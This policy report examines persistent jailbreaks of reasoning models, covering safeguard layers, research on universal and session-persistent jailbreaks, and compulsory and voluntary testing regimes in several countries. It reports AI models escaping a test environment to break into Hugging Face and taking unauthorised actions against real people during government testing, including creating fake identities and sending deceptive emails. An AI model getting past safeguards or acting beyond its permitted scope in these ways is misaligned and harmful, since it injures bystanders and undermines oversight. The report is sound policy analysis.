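# Policy responses to persistent jailbreaks in reasoning models: testing, disclosure and certification

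## What jailbreaks are and why they keep working

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and makes it do something its developer tried to prevent. The result can be as trivial as a rude poem, but governments worry mainly about help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Developers put a lot of money and work into preventing jailbreaks, but outside testers keep finding them. In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the US company Anthropic, offline worldwide. Anthropic gave its account of the episode in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

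### From prompt to answer

A language model writes text a small piece at a time, following patterns it learned in training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a huge amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. In post-training, they reward some kinds of answer and penalise others, and this largely shapes when the model helps and when it refuses.

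A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until somebody grinds it. A model without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then defended the answer. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. Writing out the steps uses more computing power per question, but it helps with problems that can be broken into steps. Many reasoning models also work as agents, using software that lets them search the web, run code or operate other programs over many rounds. A jailbroken agent can therefore take harmful actions as well as write harmful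 text.

Users interact with a system, of which the model is only one part. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Some safeguards are in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and others are in the rest of the system. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can run it without the safeguards that sit outside the model.

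### The layers a request passes

"Safeguards" covers everything a developer does to stop misuse. Suppose a user asks a model to look for security holes in software.

Access controls come first and determine who may use which model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners. Such controls fail when a company cannot tell who is using its models. The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

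Next, a safety classifier, which is a separate, smaller model, reads the prompt and blocks it if it scores as dangerous. The classifier can miss a dangerous request by mistake, or because a user worded the request to deceive it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, noted in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a classifier's small size is also a weakness, because the main model may understand text that the classifier does not. AISI also found that developers often build a classifier for one kind of misuse, typically biological, and leave other kinds much less well defended.

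If the prompt gets through, the next safeguard is the model's refusal training, the part of post-training that rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which a common training method taught a model to avoid harmful material without removing what it had learned in pre-training, so a jailbreak could still bring that knowledge out.

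Another classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. This check is easier in one respect, because the classifier can use both the question and the answer, but harm does not always show in the text. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks in AI agents, warns that an agent can give a safe final response while its planning, memory or use of tools remains compromised. Finally, the developer may monitor for misuse by searching past conversations for patterns, and may ban the people responsible, but by then the user already has the answer.

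Developers stack these layers because each one lets some attacks through. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Sources differ on how much the extra layers help. *SoK* found that modern models already have strong baseline defences, and that adding more may bring only marginal gains while raising costs and causing more refusals of harmless requests. AISI's results are more encouraging: its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and over 7 hours to break another released six months later, after several companies had added layers. The two findings are compatible, because a developer that invests heavily in one domain can make attacks there much harder, but adding any filter to any agent won't necessarily do the same.

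### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak is a technique that unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests. Suppose a developer has forbidden a cookery assistant to give out dessert recipes. An odd phrasing that produces the recipe for lemon tart but fails for trifle and meringue is a narrow jailbreak. A passage of text that works with any dessert question is a universal one.

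Now suppose the developer had also blocked fruit salad as a precaution. A trick that yields only fruit salad technically beats the safeguards but does almost no harm. Anthropic calls such cases minor jailbreaks. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. It considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 minor at most.

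Universal jailbreaks worry testers most, because a serious criminal project takes many exchanges with a model. In a talk on the *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI distinguishes getting a model to say something toxic once from having a recipe that consistently extracts harmful and accurate information. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards. Results since then have been more mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that thousands of hours of testing, by the US government and AISI among others, had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A month later, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Fable 5 and one other model had withstood its attacks, but that it had jailbroken two other models from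 leading developers for under $300 each.

A jailbreak's severity depends on its capability gain, or uplift, as well as its breadth. Uplift is what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available, so a universal jailbreak of a weak model may provide very little.

### Two senses of "persistent"

People who call jailbreaks persistent can mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

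Jailbreaks are a recurring vulnerability, meaning a weakness that returns in new models, or in new forms, after each fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers consistently find others. For example, The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI developed a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

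The other is session persistence, the tendency of a model, once jailbroken, to keep complying for the rest of a conversation or task. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 15 models. The researchers began with 320 harmful test questions and four known attacks. Wherever an attack succeeded, they asked 11 related follow-up questions without attacking again. On average, 53% to 65% of these follow-ups drew a harmful answer, depending on the attack. The researchers also asked unrelated harmful questions, whether or not the opening attack had worked, and 20% to 29% of these drew harmful answers. Between 9% and 12% of the whole set had withstood a direct attack and drew a harmful answer only in this second round. Results varied widely between models, and Claude 3 Sonnet, the only closed one, answered at most 18% of the related follow-ups. Because the models date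 from 2023 and 2024, the study establishes that the effect exists but is weak evidence of its size today.

The effect is more serious for agents, because one wrong action may be irreversible. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) describes two jailbroken agents that received the same safety warning before their next step. The one running on a Mistral model completed a legitimate payment settlement and withheld an unsafe transfer, while the one running on a Qwen model made the transfer. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that a user's influence can outlast the conversation when a system stores memories, and that many systems look safer in one-question tests than in realistic sessions. One-question tests miss effects that persist through a session.

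### Why a patch does not end the matter

Programmers can often trace a security flaw in ordinary software to particular lines of code and rewrite them, which removes that flaw, though others will turn up. A jailbreak can seldom be traced to a specific part of the model. Because a model accepts any text, nobody can list all the inputs that need to be made safe, so developers usually fix a jailbreak by training a classifier on examples of it. After the June report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, an impressive rate that applies only to that technique.

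A second difficulty is that the same request can have an innocent or a criminal purpose. A request to find security holes in a program may come from its maintainer or from a thief, and the wording may not reveal which. AISI suggests that this partly explains why safeguards work better against some kinds of misuse than others, because misuse that resembles little legitimate work is easier to block without hindering honest users. Cybersecurity is close to the worst case, since defenders and attackers do much of the same work.

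A developer who wants to miss fewer harmful requests has to refuse more harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful request but wrongly flags one harmless request in a hundred. Out of a million requests, it stops the 10 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Real rates will differ, but the imbalance remains wherever misuse is rare. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The classifier it added in June flags even more harmless requests during routine coding.

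Models do not seem to become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). AISI judged that resistance depended instead on how much effort the developer had put into defence. Open-weight models are even harder to protect, because developers cannot patch copies they no longer host.

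Ball and colleagues also give a formal argument that filtering can never be complete. They consider a filter that screens prompts on their way to a model. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model (otherwise it could replace the model), that it cannot see the model's internals, and that innocent prompts are varied. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which a person can set quickly but nobody can solve without a long, fixed stretch of computation. On these assumptions, they prove that there are models for which no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. A companion theorem covers filters on answers, even filters that run for longer than the model, in settings where the harm in an answer is itself hard to judge. Neither theorem establishes whether any commercial model is among those affected. Ball and colleagues grant that the model in their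 main proof may behave in a contrived way, but point out that a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, let thieves steal more than $60 million in 2016. Their broader conclusion, that external filters cannot achieve safety, is right if "safety" means a guarantee, but their proofs don't rule out a filter that defeats most attackers most of the time.

Anthropic says that full resistance is "probably impossible" for any AI model. Developers have an interest in being held to a standard short of perfection, but the government testers who attack Anthropic's products have given no reason to doubt this. AISI argues that safeguards are still useful because they increase the effort an attack takes and delay misuse. Strong defences on the most capable models give society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

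### The policy answers and the disputed questions

If safeguards will keep failing occasionally, someone has to look for the failures, receive reports of them and decide how to respond. Governments have set up bodies to do some of this work. AISI does it in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for the US government. In industry, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety.

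Five policy answers compete for support:

- Compulsory testing: the law would require adversarial testing, or red-teaming, before release, meaning deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards.
- Voluntary testing: developers would open their models to governments and outside evaluators by agreement.
- Coordinated disclosure: researchers would report a jailbreak privately to those who can fix it and publish after an agreed delay. Most versions include a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action and account bans.
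- Independent certification: an outside body would audit a product or a company and state whether it meets a published standard.
- Defences outside the model: regulators would concentrate on how people use AI and on protecting whatever a jailbroken model might help to attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A government could adopt several of these at once, and the disagreement is largely about which it should rely on most. That depends on four questions. Do reasoning models need rules of their own? Can anyone measure resistance to jailbreaks well enough to decide whether a company may release a model? When does a jailbreak justify withdrawing a model that people already use? Can anyone certify an embodied system, such as a robot whose movements an AI model helps choose, if a jailbreak works on the language model inside it?

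## The case for compulsory adversarial testing before release

A compulsory testing law would bar developers from releasing a powerful model until someone had seriously tried to break its safeguards. Supporters agree that companies should not be free to skip this testing, but they disagree about who should do it and whether a bad result should block the release.

### Why supporters want a law

The argument starts from competition. Testing takes time, and a company that finds a serious jailbreak a week before launch has to choose between fixing it and beating a rival to market. A careful company therefore loses ground to a careless one unless the law makes both test. Some people in the industry seem to see a similar problem. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep.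 Whitesides, which was announcing a bill in response. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement concerned the speed of AI research, not jailbreaks, but a company that slows down alone for either reason mostly helps its competitors.

Test results, such as FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, show that some developers try much harder than others to prevent jailbreaks. In May 2026, FAR.AI's testers also found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek worked unchanged on its new DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even a simple test required by law would catch this kind of failure.

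Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has complained that AI models are less regulated than restaurants. He has a professional stake in the matter. According to AI Frontiers' profile *Adam Gleave*, FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release and for the European Union's AI Office afterwards, and he sits on the scientific panel set up under the EU's AI law. He also has more direct experience than most of how companies behave when nobody can compel them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act at all.

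US developers currently submit models to CAISI for testing by choice and can stop whenever they like. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that nobody would accept this in other industries with comparable risks. Legal advice may also lead companies to make fewer and vaguer promises. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Political support for regulating AI is also unsteady. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate them.

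Sexton compares AI with other dangerous products, pointing out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Members of Congress who sponsor testing bills make similar arguments. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs said in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff compares AI with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he argues that legislators failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves.

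Medicines are an imperfect analogy for AI models. Drug approval works because regulators can measure a drug's risks in trials, observe manufacturers and keep unapproved products off the market. A drug also stays the same after approval, and it has no equivalent of users searching for jailbreaks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early statement of the case for regulating "frontier" models (the most capable ones), named three distinctive features of these models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and capabilities are hard to stop from spreading. All three are reasons to check a model before release, while a mistake can still be reversed, but the first two are also reasons to expect less from the check than from a drug trial.

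Sexton's most persuasive argument is that Washington already controls releases, but without rules. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 came after another company found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations, not after any systematic finding that the model was more dangerous than others. Sexton doubts that the same warning about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, would have led to the same order. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing a de facto licensing system based on a framework that the administration had not published. If the government is going to decide which models the public may use, a statute would at least let companies know in advance what they have to show.

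### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the law that supporters of compulsory testing want. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing only for models with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users.

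Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and this includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing in order to find and reduce systemic risks.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
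- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

Under the EU rule, the developer must itself run adversarial tests and act on the results. Article 55 sets no pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate, and no official has to approve the release, so the rule is much weaker than a licensing requirement.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that they have another adequate way of doing so. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

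The chapter adds to Article 55 by requiring safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure, and it gives jailbreaking as an example. If a company's case for releasing a model depends on its safeguards, the company must examine how far people could get around them. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company looked for evaluators early and properly and found none. The company reports all this to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model.

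The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model may have caused serious disruption to critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines apply when something has already gone badly wrong, so a researcher who finds a universal jailbreak but harms nobody with it would not normally trigger them.

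The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can be fined just for refusing a request for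 information, and the AI Office can also have a model taken off the market.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice, and expected to intensify them after August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned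 of the break-in from a company's blog post.

Staffing may be a bigger problem than legal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office cannot run many attacks of its own, it will have to rely on what the companies send it.

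In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The Omnibus left Article 55 in force, along with the AI Office's powers to enforce it, although some people thought the whole Act had been postponed.

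### American states: publish and report

California nearly went further than the EU. In 2024, the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit, before releasing a model. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

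The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, requires publication instead. A large developer, meaning one with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law. None of these laws prescribes an adversarial test.

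A company in California could therefore publish a framework with very little about jailbreaks and still comply. If it commits to adversarial testing in that framework, however, it must do the testing, because SB 53 penalises developers that break their own frameworks. This partly answers the complaint that promises lapse, though companies still choose what to promise. John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank. He argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory transparency because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology.

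Prosecutors have also invoked other laws. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and suggested that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* also describes subpoenas from Alabama in August and California in September. Such investigations can seriously burden a company, but they begin after an incident.

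### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law required adversarial testing. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Several members of Congress had proposed stronger measures.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test the most powerful models with attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks that officials expect in the real world. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's summary *S. 2938*. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from the Office of Sen. Josh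 Hawley, describes a duty to submit information before deployment. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that had done badly. The Nextgov article *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) therefore overstates the bill's strictness in reporting that no model could go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria. The bill's last recorded action was its referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

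Three newer proposals would let the government block a model outright. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, but they divide the work differently. Two rely on independent verification organisations, private auditors that the government would license.

| Proposal | Who would test | What could stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
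|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Department of Energy | Failure to take part in the programme | In committee |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Lack of a licence | Announced 3 December |
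| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | A government order against a dangerous model | Revised bill, without its original Republican co-sponsor |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, and it is the only one of the three newer ones with sponsors from both parties. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before public release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which several generations of models could appear.

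None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it in the next one. Their chances will be better then, because most of them are Democrats and Democrats won both chambers in November. The president could still veto any bill that passes.

Much of the argument in Congress has been about pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Companies dislike having to follow up to 50 sets of rules, and for much of 2026 Congress seemed likely to relieve them of this in exchange for federal oversight. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described the first version, a draft of the Great American AI Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Their FRONTIER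 Act followed in July and dropped the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that state laws would fall immediately while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to establish. It also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with another override of state law.

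Anthropic then circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it would be with no new law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. By December the political trend had reversed, and none of the three newest proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor", meaning that states could set stricter rules.

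### China and South Korea

China has required a form of testing before release since 2023. A company that offers a public chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under the accompanying technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The second limit is a good idea because it stops a company from passing by refusing everything, and Western proposals lack it. But the standard is largely concerned with political and other unlawful content, and a model that refuses a direct question may still answer after a jailbreak. DeepSeek operates under these rules, yet FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer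 to the European model. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, but the Act prescribes no particular adversarial test. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

### Cost, delay and tests that go stale

Existing laws and bills cover only companies that spend or earn a great deal, which largely answers the common objection that compulsory testing would crush small developers. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs many millions of dollars, so few start-ups will cross the EU's threshold. The June federal draft applied only to developers with over $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the original FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would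 publish reports, large ones would also need a certificate that they followed their chosen framework, and only the very largest would have an auditor judge whether their safety practices were adequate, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. Some adversarial testing also appears to be cheap, since FAR.AI spent under $300 on each leading model it broke. But training gets cheaper every year, so a small developer could eventually build a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds.

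Delay is a more serious objection. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, concedes that developers release models every few months while the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. A slow review would also keep better tools from the people who defend computer networks. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first and put time limits on any decision to block a model. AISI needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but showing that a well-defended model has no such jailbreak takes far more work, as the thousands of hours spent on Fable 5 suggest. A shortage of testers is a more likely cause of delay than the time attacks take. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. A law that made testing compulsory without funding it would lead to either long waits or superficial tests.

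Sexton also admits that the power to approve models could be abused. A future administration could hold up a company's model because it disliked the company. Handing the decision to private auditors would reduce that risk but create a conflict of interest, since developers would be paying them. A statute could help prevent political abuse by setting a time limit for decisions, requiring published reasons and granting a right of appeal. The June order offered Anthropic very little of this protection.

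Some critics think testing at release comes too late. Writing for the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. The Hugging Face break-in supports this view, because OpenAI's models caused the damage during testing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* calls for regulators to step in even earlier, before development begins. These are good reasons to extend a testing law to internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would. They matter less for jailbreaks, which are mainly dangerous once outsiders can use the model.

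The hardest objection is that a test shows only how a model behaved on the day it was tested. Attackers keep inventing techniques, and developers keep changing their safeguards. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them. Supporters reply that the duty to test should continue after release. The EU's Code already requires companies to monitor their models and update their risk assessments, and Sexton wants evaluations to run continuously because judging a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

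*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report how a model performs both before and after they add safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be harmless, or it may give expert help with a weapon once someone jailbreaks it, and only the test without safeguards can show which. That result should also stay useful for longer, because when somebody finds a new jailbreak a year later, officials will already have a reasonable idea of the most dangerous help the model could give.

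Even so, a testing law alone would probably not have prevented the events of June 2026. Fable 5 had already been through extensive voluntary testing, and the government still acted when another jailbreak was found. To make a difference, the law would also have needed to specify how serious a later jailbreak must be before the government can act. Compulsory testing would change the behaviour of developers that now test very little the most, and a law that reached them could be quite modest.

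## The case for voluntary testing with governments and outside evaluators

Voluntary testing relies on developers' consent and gives officials no power to forbid a launch. The United States and Britain both test models this way. Supporters think it gets testers better access than a law would, while critics doubt that the American version is really voluntary.

### Why agreement might work better than law

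Governments know things about attackers that companies do not. For example, an intelligence agency may know which control systems a hostile state is trying to break into, so it can tell whether a model's answer would help with the hard part of an attack or only repeat what is in textbooks. Officials can't publish that knowledge or share it with a company's engineers, but they can use it to build a secret test. This is a good reason for governments to test models, but a weaker reason to make the testing voluntary, since officials could run the same test if a statute required it.

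Speed is a better argument for the voluntary approach. President Trump ordered a testing framework on 2 June 2026, and officials finished it by 1 August, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Attack methods also change quickly. Testers working by agreement can respond within days, but a testing method written into law stays there until legislators change it. Legislators can reduce this problem by leaving the details to a code, as the EU did.

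Supporters also expect companies to be more candid with a tester who can't refuse them a licence. A company that only wants advice has less to lose than a licence applicant by giving the tester an unfinished model, a version without safeguards, and access to the engineers who know where the weak points are. By late 2025, AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested, yet it was still testing leading companies' models in 2026, which gives this argument some support.

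### What government testers do

A government test before release measures both how much harm the model could do without its safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to get past.

Testers need a version of the model that the public never sees. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access, turned off key cyber classifiers and ran cybersecurity evaluations. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Someone testing the public product, with its classifiers on, might never have seen this behaviour. But a test this realistic can hurt bystanders, so testers also need safeguards. AISI's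 researchers do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets, and they are building new network controls and live monitoring.

In the second part, testers attack the safeguards the developer plans to release and report what gets through. The developer then makes changes, and the testers try again. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after Anthropic added its new classifier in June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of this because, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the June order into effect.

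In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A CNN report carried by KEYT put its staff at only roughly 30. Some officials would rather give the work to the National Security Agency (NSA). Others reply that only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the testing.

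### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sided mostly with the security agencies. Its testing scheme has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold.
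2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official) and others. A model that qualifies is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

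The 30-day period was a compromise. An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period also ends sooner than many summaries of the order suggest. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the period runs up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer keeps changing its safeguards between the two releases, the government may have tested a version that the public never uses.

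A larger gap is that the order does not mention safeguards or jailbreaks. The benchmark measures what a model can do, so two models with equal hacking skill would both qualify, even if one resisted almost every attack and the other failed immediately. Officials with 30 days of access can also test the safeguards, but the order does not require them to. The benchmark also does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

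A separate part of the order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Companies and agencies that join are supposed to coordinate their searches for security flaws, check what they find and release the most urgent patches first. This could limit the damage from a jailbreak, since a criminal who gets a model to find a flaw gains nothing if someone has already fixed it. But the clearinghouse collects flaws in ordinary software, so a jailbreak would not obviously belong there.

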